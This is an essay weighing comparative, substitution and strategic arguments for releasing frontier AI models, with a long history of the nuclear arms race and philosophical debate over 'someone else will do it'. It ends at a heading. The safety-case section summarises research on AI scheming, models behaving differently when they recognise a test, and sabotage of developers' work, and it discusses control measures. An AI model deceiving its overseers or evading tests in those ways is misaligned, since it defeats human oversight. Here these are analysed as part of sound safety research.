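# Relative-risk arguments for deploying frontier AI without an absolute safety case

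## What it means to argue from rivals' risk

A relative-risk argument is an argument that a company may develop or release an AI model because of how the model's risk compares with that of rivals' models. Such arguments arise for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build. These companies accept that such models could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, and they have published policies for limiting the danger. If a company cannot show that a new model is acceptably safe, it can hold the model back, or it can argue that holding back would do little good because other companies' models are as dangerous or have weaker protections.

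### Safety cases and fixed limits

In other dangerous industries, developers show that a system is safe enough by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It gives the example of an aircraft engine, whose maker argues from the design decisions that reduced the chance of harm throughout development, not from the fact that no test plane has crashed. A test such as a simulated bird strike is one step among many in that argument.

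The burden of proof lies with the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The developer also has to state an objective that defines what would count as safe enough, and absolute and relative standards define this differently.

An absolute standard limits a model's own risk, and the limit stays the same whatever other developers do. In an example safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has a one-in-ten-million chance or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period as an example limit. For a one-year deployment, these limits differ by a factor of 10,000, so people who agree on having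 an absolute standard may still disagree widely about where to set it.

Objectives can also be comparative. Makers of self-driving cars commonly aim to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. This standard is fairly stable because human drivers do not get worse when another carmaker neglects safety, whereas a standard based on rival products can weaken when those products become less safe.

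AI companies mostly work from safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Nine of the twelve had set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Nine had set conditions for halting a deployment.

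One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models Anthropic promises safeguards (measures against misuse, theft or misbehaviour): filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may bypass the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft. The risk that remains with these safeguards in place is the residual risk. Models can't be ranked by danger on ability alone, because a very capable model with strong safeguards can have a lower residual risk than a weaker model with none.

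To make a safety case, a company must do more than follow its framework. Buhl and colleagues point out that it must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays below the thresholds, or has the promised safeguards, is safe enough. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the company's requirements depend on what other developers do.

Even a threshold that mentions no competitor depends on a baseline, which is the state of the world, including other available models, against which a developer measures what a new model adds. METR's collection of policy texts shows that OpenAI measures biological assistance to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. These baselines are all fixed.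 A developer who instead used today's world, including every rival model, might find that the same system adds almost nothing.

### Why an absolute case becomes hard to make

The easiest safety case to write shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. In their account, a team of testers works out how users, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. They then devise proxy tasks, easier than the real thing, which any model able to carry out those plans could also do. They train the model on these tasks to bring out whatever ability it has. If it still fails, and nothing is likely to change that during the deployment, the model probably cannot carry out the plans. Even this argument has a weakness, because the testers must be about as inventive as the people who will later try to misuse the model.

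Once the model passes the proxy tasks, the developer can no longer use this argument. The model is then more dangerous, and the developer has to make a harder argument, either that control measures would stop the model from doing harm or that the model is trustworthy and would not do harm though it could. At a later stage, Clymer and colleagues expect developers to defer to the judgment of AI advisers that they have already found trustworthy. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no well-established methods existed for supporting any of these arguments. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if a model can recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

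By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Anthropic (2026) wrote, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy, that it could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such studies finish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models' ability to do AI research was also getting harder to measure.

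In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, forecast whether AI companies would produce high-assurance safety cases, which are auditable arguments that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final). His yardstick for "very unlikely" was a total risk of 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing such cases if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. He also thought it unlikely that any company would hold back alone because it lacked one.

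He reasoned partly that a high-assurance case would very likely require security against theft good enough to stop the most determined operations of the most capable states, which he did not expect any company to achieve in four years. He was also concerned about scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. He thought it about 15% likely that all the evidence on scheming would come out well. Even then, he might put the chance of scheming at 3%, about twelve times the whole 0.25% budget, and the developer would need other sources of assurance. Control measures might reduce the risk tenfold, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that this would prove too burdensome to achieve. On optimistic assumptions, he estimated that AI systems could add six years' worth of safety work, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases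 themselves.

Anthropic's February 2026 announcement supports Greenblatt's view on security. It quotes the research organisation RAND as judging RAND's highest security level, the one Greenblatt had in mind, "currently not possible". Reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments have been more mixed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low, in part because a staff survey that Anthropic cited had problems with its sample size and questions. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, though it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

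That agreement is evidence that a developer can still persuade an informed outsider, but it does not give the public a case they can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

The argument has also grown more complicated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about the risk that a misaligned model does serious harm in a high-stakes setting, and only one of them is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the models' dispositions and the company's ability to catch bad behaviour in time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic rated this risk "low" in August,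 up from "very low" in February. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting its own standard for this risk, which is to have a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and no company scored above a D+ on existential safety. Greenblatt's four-year forecast runs until the start of 2029, so it is too early to judge, but the trend so far supports it.

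Feakins and colleagues would blame some of the difficulty of making a safety case on developers' method. Greenblatt has also objected that writing a safety case pushes researchers to argue for safety when they should be gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that safety engineers in established fields add evidence to the case from the first design decision until the system is retired. They think AI developers have copied only the last step, and call a finished model safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. If they are right, developers could ease some of the difficulty by starting earlier, for example by choosing training methods that limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

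### Three versions of the argument

A developer who cannot make an absolute safety case may argue instead from the risk its rivals pose. People tend to conflate three such arguments, which have different premises and would be made true by different facts.

(a) Comparison: "our model is no more dangerous than theirs."

1. A rival has released a model, and it is still available.
2. The developer's own model has a residual risk no higher than the rival's.
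3. A developer may release a model that is no riskier than one already available.
4. So the developer may release its model.

For this argument to work, the developer must know how much risk remains in both models after safeguards, across every serious kind of harm. It has its own test results, but for the rival's model it has mostly what the rival has chosen to publish. The rival's release must also be an acceptable standard to judge by, which is a moral premise that testing cannot establish. The argument does not, however, require predicting what would happen if the developer held back.

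(b) Substitution: "the harm would happen anyway."

1. People who would misuse the developer's model can get a rival's model.
2. If the developer withheld its model, they would use the rival's to the same effect.
3. So the release adds little or no harm to the baseline.
4. A developer may release a model that adds little or no harm.
5. So the developer may release its model.

This version of the argument depends on what would-be attackers would do without the developer's model. The rival's model must be as good at the particular dangerous task, and the same people must be able to obtain it and bypass its safeguards as easily. It must also stay available whether or not the developer deploys its own. The argument covers only what people do with a model, so it doesn't address the risk that the model itself will sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic's policy similarly defines a "marginal risk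 analysis" as an argument that the risks of its own systems are relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably posed" by others. The word "unavoidably" means that comparing risks isn't enough, because the rivals' risks must also exist whatever Anthropic does.

(c) Strategy: "if we hold back, less careful developers lead."

1. If the developer holds back, less careful developers will carry on and take the lead.
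2. The leading developers have a large influence on how safely everyone builds AI.
3. By staying in front, the developer would reduce the total risk by more than its own model adds.
4. A developer may impose a risk of its own if the total risk is lower as a result.
5. So the developer may build and release its model.

Anthropic makes this argument in the same policy. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened. Greenblatt, writing from outside the companies, similarly would not want a notably more responsible company to pause in many circumstances, because it could use its more powerful but unproven systems to reduce the risk from everyone else.

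The strategic argument requires the most forecasting. The developer must be more careful than the rivals who would overtake it, and those rivals must be unwilling to slow down if it does. Pausing must lose the developer its lead, and having the lead must benefit safety. Releasing the model must also help to keep the lead, since a company could continue its research without selling the model. A developer could make this argument even while admitting that its model is the most dangerous in the world, because the argument does not require the model to be as safe as its rivals' models.

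Parity of risk alone doesn't establish the substitution argument or the strategic one. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one model is already out. If the two chances are independent, the second release raises the total risk from 1% to 1.99%, so its marginal risk (the risk with the release minus the risk without it) is nearly the full 1%. Substitution holds only if attackers would otherwise have used the first model. If every attacker would have done so to the same effect, the total stays at 1% and the marginal risk is zero. The strategic argument doesn't follow from parity either, because if the two companies are equally careful, neither has a less careful rival to keep out of the lead.

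## 1939 to 1961: the argument that the enemy would build the weapon first

Scientists and officials used the strategic argument to justify building the atomic bomb before Germany, the hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union, and then a large missile force to match the one the Soviet Union was supposedly acquiring. Historians can now compare what people believed about each rival with what it was doing, and see what happened to each programme when better information arrived.

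### The atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of a nuclear fission bomb. They asked for research funding, a liaison between the government and the physicists, and attention to the supply of uranium ore (Library of Congress, 2020). They also warned about Germany. Einstein (1939) wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official named von Weizsäcker was attached to a Berlin institute where researchers were repeating American work on uranium. This evidence was slender, since it would fit ordinary research as well as a bomb project.

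Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, set out this reasoning for the British government in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They argued that no shelter could protect large numbers of people from a uranium bomb, so if Germany had one, or was going to have one, the best reply would be to threaten it with another. Britain should therefore start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. But they thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had realised that separating uranium isotopes would make a bomb feasible, and they urged secrecy in case a rumour gave a German scientist the idea.

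Their case required only that Britain be unable to rule out a German effort to build the weapon, and that a wrong guess could be disastrous. Germany did not have to be ahead, or even trying. Such an argument is hard to answer without good intelligence from inside the rival's programme, and in 1940 the Allies had very little.

Germany gave up on building a bomb early. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists on the German project judged that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other arms. Belfield and Ruhl report in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that Hitler decided against an all-out effort. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, was taking shape in the same months. Belfield and Ruhl think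 the scientists who pushed for it made the right choice, given how little they knew in 1942. But Belfield and Ruhl argue that better intelligence could have freed much money and labour for the rest of the war effort (the project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944) and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons.

In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German nuclear research, reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist Einstein had mentioned in his 1939 letter to Roosevelt. The mission's scientists concluded from the papers that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

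Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the project's weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He had suspected for some time that the German threat was small, because the Americans were taking so long that the Germans were unlikely to finish first. He stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, as he explained in a passage reproduced in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009). When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

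In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says that security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented. The head of intelligence conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat could not discuss with his colleagues whether the original reason for their work still held.

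He gathered why others had stayed from conversations before he left and long after. Most often they told him they were curious whether the theory would prove correct. Some thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

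Rotblat's account is one man's recollection, published forty years afterwards, and he had reason to remember his own choice as the clear one. The argument about Japan deserves more weight than an excuse, because it was a new reason for the bomb that did not depend on Germany. Some of the project's leaders may never have seen Germany as the main reason for the bomb. Rotblat recalled that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

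In June 1945, a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan in what became known as the Franck Report. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start within a few years, and predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Frisch and Peierls had concluded that Britain should hurry because a rival could build the weapon. Franck's group concluded from the same kind of fact that the United States should seek international control before it did anything to start a race. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later.

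### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Americans knew about it only because Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for a long-range detection system, which was ready just in time. The Soviet government announced nothing until President Harry Truman revealed the test about three weeks later (Holloway 1996).

This time Americans had underestimated the rival. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists guessed that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, and it took four years and six weeks from the first American test. The physicist Herbert York (1975) writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that nearly everyone in government was still astonished, because they had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and because they thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.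 *Making the H-Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports instead that informed scientific opinion still put a Soviet bomb years away. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if opinion had shifted since 1945. It seems to have done so, because in July 1949 American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

Belfield and Ruhl point out that without the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built a bomb so quickly. The previous race had therefore created part of the danger that now seemed to demand a response.

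Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller wanted to respond with the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, which would use an atomic explosion to set off a far larger fusion explosion. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. None of the eight members present supported a crash programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. Its members objected to the weapon itself, because once scientists had worked out how to ignite it, they could make it as large as they liked by adding cheap fuel, and it would serve mainly to kill civilians over hundreds of square miles.

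Six members wanted the United States to commit itself without conditions never to build it. They had an answer for anyone who said that the Russians might succeed:

- An American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from developing the weapon.
- If the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

They also hoped that American restraint would set an example, though their answer about retaliation would hold even if no other country followed it. In a minority statement, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that the United States would probably detect any test by a country that broke the pledge, and could rely on the same atomic stockpile in a war. No one on the committee proposed disarming, and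 York stresses that the members also recommended more atomic weapons for the battlefield and supported research on boosting atomic bombs with a small amount of fusion fuel.

Supporters of the Super replied that the Soviets would eventually build one. They argued that if the United States held back, it would be choosing to become a second-class power at best and surrendering at worst. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other.

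The Atomic Energy Commission (1949), in a report printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, told Truman that it could not finally decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Its five members had split three to two against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop the Soviets from getting it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the matter for seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy (1982), in *The New York Review of Books*, relays an account by an aide to the secretary of state, in which Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

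Truman had asked only about Soviet ability. For his conclusion to follow, it also had to be true that the Soviet Union would go ahead whatever the United States did, and that the United States would be in serious danger if it started later.

The evidence since then supports him on Soviet intentions. York himself accepts that both countries had studied the weapon seriously for years and began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, found no sign that Stalin hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas lay behind the Soviet hydrogen bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The advisers' hope of setting an example looks weak given this evidence, and Bundy observes that neither Oppenheimer nor his colleague James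 Conant ever gave solid reasons for it.

Some evidence suggests that the American announcement sped up the Soviet programme. According to *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996), a Soviet government committee discussed how to ensure progress on the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive, and on 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered work on two designs. The designs were not new, so Truman's decision cannot have started the Soviet effort. The timing suggests that it may have raised the priority, though Soviet leaders had their own reasons to press on after their successful test the previous August.

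York examined the remaining premise, that starting later would have been dangerous. He imagined that the United States gave up the Super in 1950 and the Soviet Union carried on regardless. In August 1953, as in reality, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb of a few hundred kilotons that drew part of its energy from fusion. York thought this would have changed little, because by then the United States would have had an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons. But American analysts would have recognised the fusion, and the government would have begun its own crash programme. At the pace of the real programme, the United States would have tested a multimegaton bomb in April 1956. York expected it to go faster, because computers had improved a great deal since 1950 and research on boosted bombs would have continued, so he put the test between September 1955 and April 1956.

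The Soviet Union tested its first true superbomb on 22 November 1955. In what York called the "worst plausible" world, the date of that test would have been the same, and the United States would have been between two months ahead and about five months behind. Such a lag would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into a large stock of weapons takes several years and the United States had more capacity to produce them.

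York thought it more likely that the Soviet test would have been delayed until 1957 or 1958. The United States had actually exploded a ten-megaton device in November 1952, which showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and they may have learned something about it from the fallout. York reasoned that they would have needed longer without an American test to learn from, and that the United States would have kept a substantial lead even if it had waited. He weighed the small risk of waiting against the chance, which he put at much less than 50 percent, that President Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev would have agreed to limit the weapon before either side had it.

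Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time, but he was comparing different weapons. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, nine months after the American test, could not be scaled up like the American device. The Soviet Union needed three years to match that device.

Bundy found York's technical case persuasive and his political case weak. He argued that any president who renounced the weapon would have suffered terrible damage at home if the Soviet Union had then appeared to break through. York also had the benefit of hindsight, while Truman could not know when the Soviet bomb would come. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial design in 1951, and York had to assume that American physicists would have found it about as quickly under other circumstances. But he did not need that assumption to make his fallback argument that the existing atomic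 stockpile would have kept the country safe even if the Soviet Union had built the weapon first. The advisory committee had told the government the same thing before Truman decided.

Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that nobody offered him the best one. The United States and the Soviet Union might have agreed not to test, since neither could be sure its weapon worked without testing it, and each could detect the other's large tests from outside. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing this. There is no record that anyone asked them to elaborate, and the secrecy around the decision kept others from taking up the idea. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted, but he complained that the government never found out because it saw the choice as racing ahead or falling behind.

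### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s American intelligence analysts feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers, and projected that it would have several hundred by the end of the decade. In July 1956 the United States began sending U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory, and their photographs showed far fewer bombers than the analysts had expected. The Soviet Union never built as many as they had projected.

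After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the fear shifted to intercontinental ballistic missiles. Officials projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them within a few years. Many American experts believed that it already had a lead that would let it blackmail other countries or even destroy American forces in a first strike, and they called for a rapid build-up. Belfield and Ruhl write that the government sidelined dissenting views from the Army and Navy.

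U-2 flights could not settle the question because they covered only part of the Soviet Union and ended after Soviet forces shot down one of the planes in May 1960. That August, the United States recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. Over the following year, satellites photographed much of the territory where the suspected missiles might have been, and the images showed almost none.

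Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the time, wrote in his memoir that the 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet Union's intercontinental ballistic missiles at exactly four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Belfield and Ruhl repeat his figure. But the September 1961 estimate, since declassified, gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which is still fewer than the United States had.

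The government did not scale back its plans to match, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had reasons besides the gap, including the desire for a force that could survive an attack, and the Soviet Union did build a large missile force later in the decade. But Belfield and Ruhl argue that the original sprint was unnecessary for deterrence and hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Ellsberg came to see his part in the sprint as the greatest mistake of his life.

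It is harder to say how far each side was building because the other did. War on the Rocks highlights three Cold War studies, two of them highly classified, whose authors worried that this "action-reaction" picture had contributed to deeply flawed American policy. If a country's weapons programme depends mostly on its own politics and institutions, a rival's restraint may do little to slow it, as Truman's advisers assumed. For the same reason, news that a rival has fallen behind may do little to slow a country's own programme.

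### Judging a rival's progress

Americans overestimated the German bomb project and the Soviet bomber and missile forces, but the Soviet atomic bomb surprised most of the government in 1949, so people do not always exaggerate the enemy. Belfield and Ruhl chose their examples to warn against mistaken sprints, and they acknowledge that some sprints are justified. The record better supports the narrower claim that a government which has not looked closely at a rival cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind, and that once its programme is under way, it finds other reasons to continue.

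In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl applied the lesson to AI, objecting to talk of an "AI gap" with China when the United States and its allies led in chips, influential research and talent. They also worried that outsiders find it harder to verify software than traditional weapons. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* draws a related contrast between AI and earlier races, in which it says anyone could tell who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. Even counting could be very difficult, and in the case of the missile gap it took a new kind of satellite, but a missile on its launch pad is at least visible from above. The engineer Missy Cummings, whom Belfield and Ruhl cite, has argued that a country can fake an advance in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals might then spend heavily trying to copy something that nobody can yet build.

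## 1973 to 2016: philosophers and race models on "someone else will do it"

The governments that built the atomic and hydrogen bombs argued mostly about facts, such as whether a rival could build the weapon and how soon. From the 1970s, philosophers asked what would follow if someone else were certain to do the harmful thing.

Bernard Williams posed the problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain on his family is harming his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but he replies that the job and the laboratory will still be there if George refuses. The job will go to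 another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist is making the offer partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

The older chemist makes the substitution argument, that the research will happen anyway, and the strategic argument, that a reluctant person should hold the post instead of an eager one. Williams thought a utilitarian, who judges acts by their results alone, would find it obvious that George should take the job, but he doubted that this answer could be right.

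Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975, reprinted in Polish in *Etyka*, 2003). He had in mind both the weapons scientist and people who used the excuse to defend British arms sales to South Africa. He noted that it would also cover hired killers and police torturers, since someone can always be found to do those jobs. Few people would accept it from a torturer, but Glover thought it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who, like him, judged acts mainly by their consequences.

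The excuse "someone else will do it" conflates three questions: whether the harm would happen anyway, whether that makes the person who causes it less responsible, and whether that person's choice affects what others do.

### Whether the harm would happen anyway

Williams designed George's case so that another chemist will take the post if George refuses it, and only one of them can hold it. But a government that one arms supplier turns away may have to pay more or accept worse weapons elsewhere, and if no supplier turns it away, it can buy from several. AI models are more like arms than like George's job, because a rival's model stays on the market when a developer releases its own. The developer is in George's position only if attackers gain nothing from having a second model.

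People who claim to make no difference often make a small one. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the villagers' 100 bowls, which hold 100 beans each. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit concludes he has harmed nobody, though the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover inferred that where harm is a matter of degree, people should count fractions of it. If 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model makes attacks slightly easier should not treat its contribution as zero.

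Glover did not apply this rule where there is a sharp cut-off, as in an election, because a surplus vote for the winner changes nothing. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considered what to do when nobody knows where the cut-off lies. He imagined a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an extra order, which would make 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm. The expected harm is therefore one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken as he sold it. Kagan allowed an exception. If the shopper knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, the 67th purchase would change nothing, and someone who judges by consequences could not object to it unless it encouraged others.

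Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, disagrees that the appeal to expected consequences always works. She maintains that in some cases one person's act has no chance of making a difference, even though many such acts together do great harm. Kagan had denied that such cases exist. If a thousand tiny increases in current take a victim from no pain to agony, he argued, at least one of them must feel different from the last, or the victim would still report no pain at the end. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, also rejects the appeal to expected consequences, because suppliers keep some slack and the chance that one purchase changes an order can therefore be much smaller than in Kagan's simple butcher example.

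Kagan's approach is still useful to a developer who is unsure what attackers would do. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developer is 90% confident that attackers would otherwise have used a rival's model to the same effect. In the other 10% of cases, the release adds the full 1% risk. The expected added risk is therefore 0.1%, which equals the example limit that Clymer and colleagues gave for a deployment.

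### Whether that makes the agent less responsible

In Williams's second story, a botanist named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill them all. Williams pointed out that if Jim refuses, utilitarians must hold him responsible for the twenty deaths, since he knew he could prevent the worse outcome. He agreed that the victims' relatives could truthfully tell Jim this. But he denied that Jim's refusal would make Pedro shoot, because Pedro and the captain have intentions of their own. Williams did not conclude that Jim should refuse, but he objected that utilitarians leave no room for the idea that people are responsible for their own acts in a way that they are not responsible for anyone else's.

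On this view, George cannot pass responsibility for his own research to the chemist who would have replaced him. If he turned the job down, that chemist's research would not be his doing. Similarly, if an AI company held back, a rival's release would not be its doing, though the company might still regret failing to prevent the harm.

Glover criticised people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing even when others suffer for their refusal. He named their attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who had said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person may have to let lies rule the world but can refuse to take part in them. Glover thought that we admire such people and then wrongly infer that they chose the right act. If Jim could not bring himself to shoot, we might think he had taken an admirable trait too far. If he explained that he was letting nineteen people die to preserve his integrity, we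 would think him self-absorbed. Glover also objected that the attitude depends on treating a harmful act as worse than a deliberate omission with the same foreseeable result, a distinction he doubted.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that some acts are wrong even if they make no difference to the outcome, and he did so without appealing to the agent's own moral purity. He imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answered that they act wrongly because they kill him together. He looked for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which in this case is both gunmen.

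Parfit extended the idea to a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the current to all of a thousand victims. As the New Statesman explains, no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, yet the victims end up in as much agony as if each had had their own torturer. Parfit again judged the torturers by what they do together, but he did not simply divide the result among them, as Glover had divided the beans. Kagan repeats one of Parfit's reasons. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, equal shares would credit each with five lives. The fifth person could then justify staying to help, even though someone else they could have saved dies as a result.

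Two AI developers can be in the gunmen's position. Suppose each has released a model capable enough to make the same attack possible. If each measures its marginal risk against a baseline that includes the other's model, each can correctly report that it added none. Neither analysis would count the attack, but Parfit's test does, because the attack would have been impossible if both developers had held back their models.

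George's case is harder to bring under Parfit's test, because the rival chemist does the research only if George refuses the job. Nefsky also doubts that appeals to fairness or participation can settle these cases unless someone first dispels the impression that the individual's act is superfluous. The philosophical blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends the excuse where others are certain to cause the harm whatever one does, because refusing would achieve nothing and the fault lies with them. The post finds a real problem only where people who follow the same moral theory each act rightly by it and together cause the harm. By that standard, a developer has a better excuse if its rivals would release their models regardless than if they are releasing them because it releases its own.

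### Whether the choice influences the others

Williams did not expect George's decision to set a precedent, because George was too obscure and other chemists had probably already made up their minds. Glover gave more weight to George's possible influence. A candidate who fails to get the weapons job will probably just complain about the job market, but one who refuses it on principle does a little to discredit the work among colleagues. Someone who refuses can also campaign against the laboratory without looking like a hypocrite, and look for more useful research. Glover also considered whether George could take the job and work as slowly as possible, but warned that someone who deceives his employer every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

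Glover conceded that these effects might not outweigh the reasons for an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects to take the job, though a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading AI company is more like Russell than George, because competitors and governments pay attention to what it does.

Glover also described spirals, in which each person's act makes the next person more likely to do the same. In a run on a currency, falling demand reduces confidence, which reduces demand further. One sale may have an imperceptible effect, but Glover would still assign the seller a share of the total harm. If developers treat each other's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken their own, the first to weaken its safeguards could likewise cause more harm than its own model does.

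He was less impressed by the question "What if everyone did that?" He thought that once the description of the act includes the fact that someone else would take the job, the question usually gives the same answer as asking about one person's act. If the description leaves out how others will react, following the answer can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country followed. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic based its argument about pausing alone on the same worry.

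### A race with numbers

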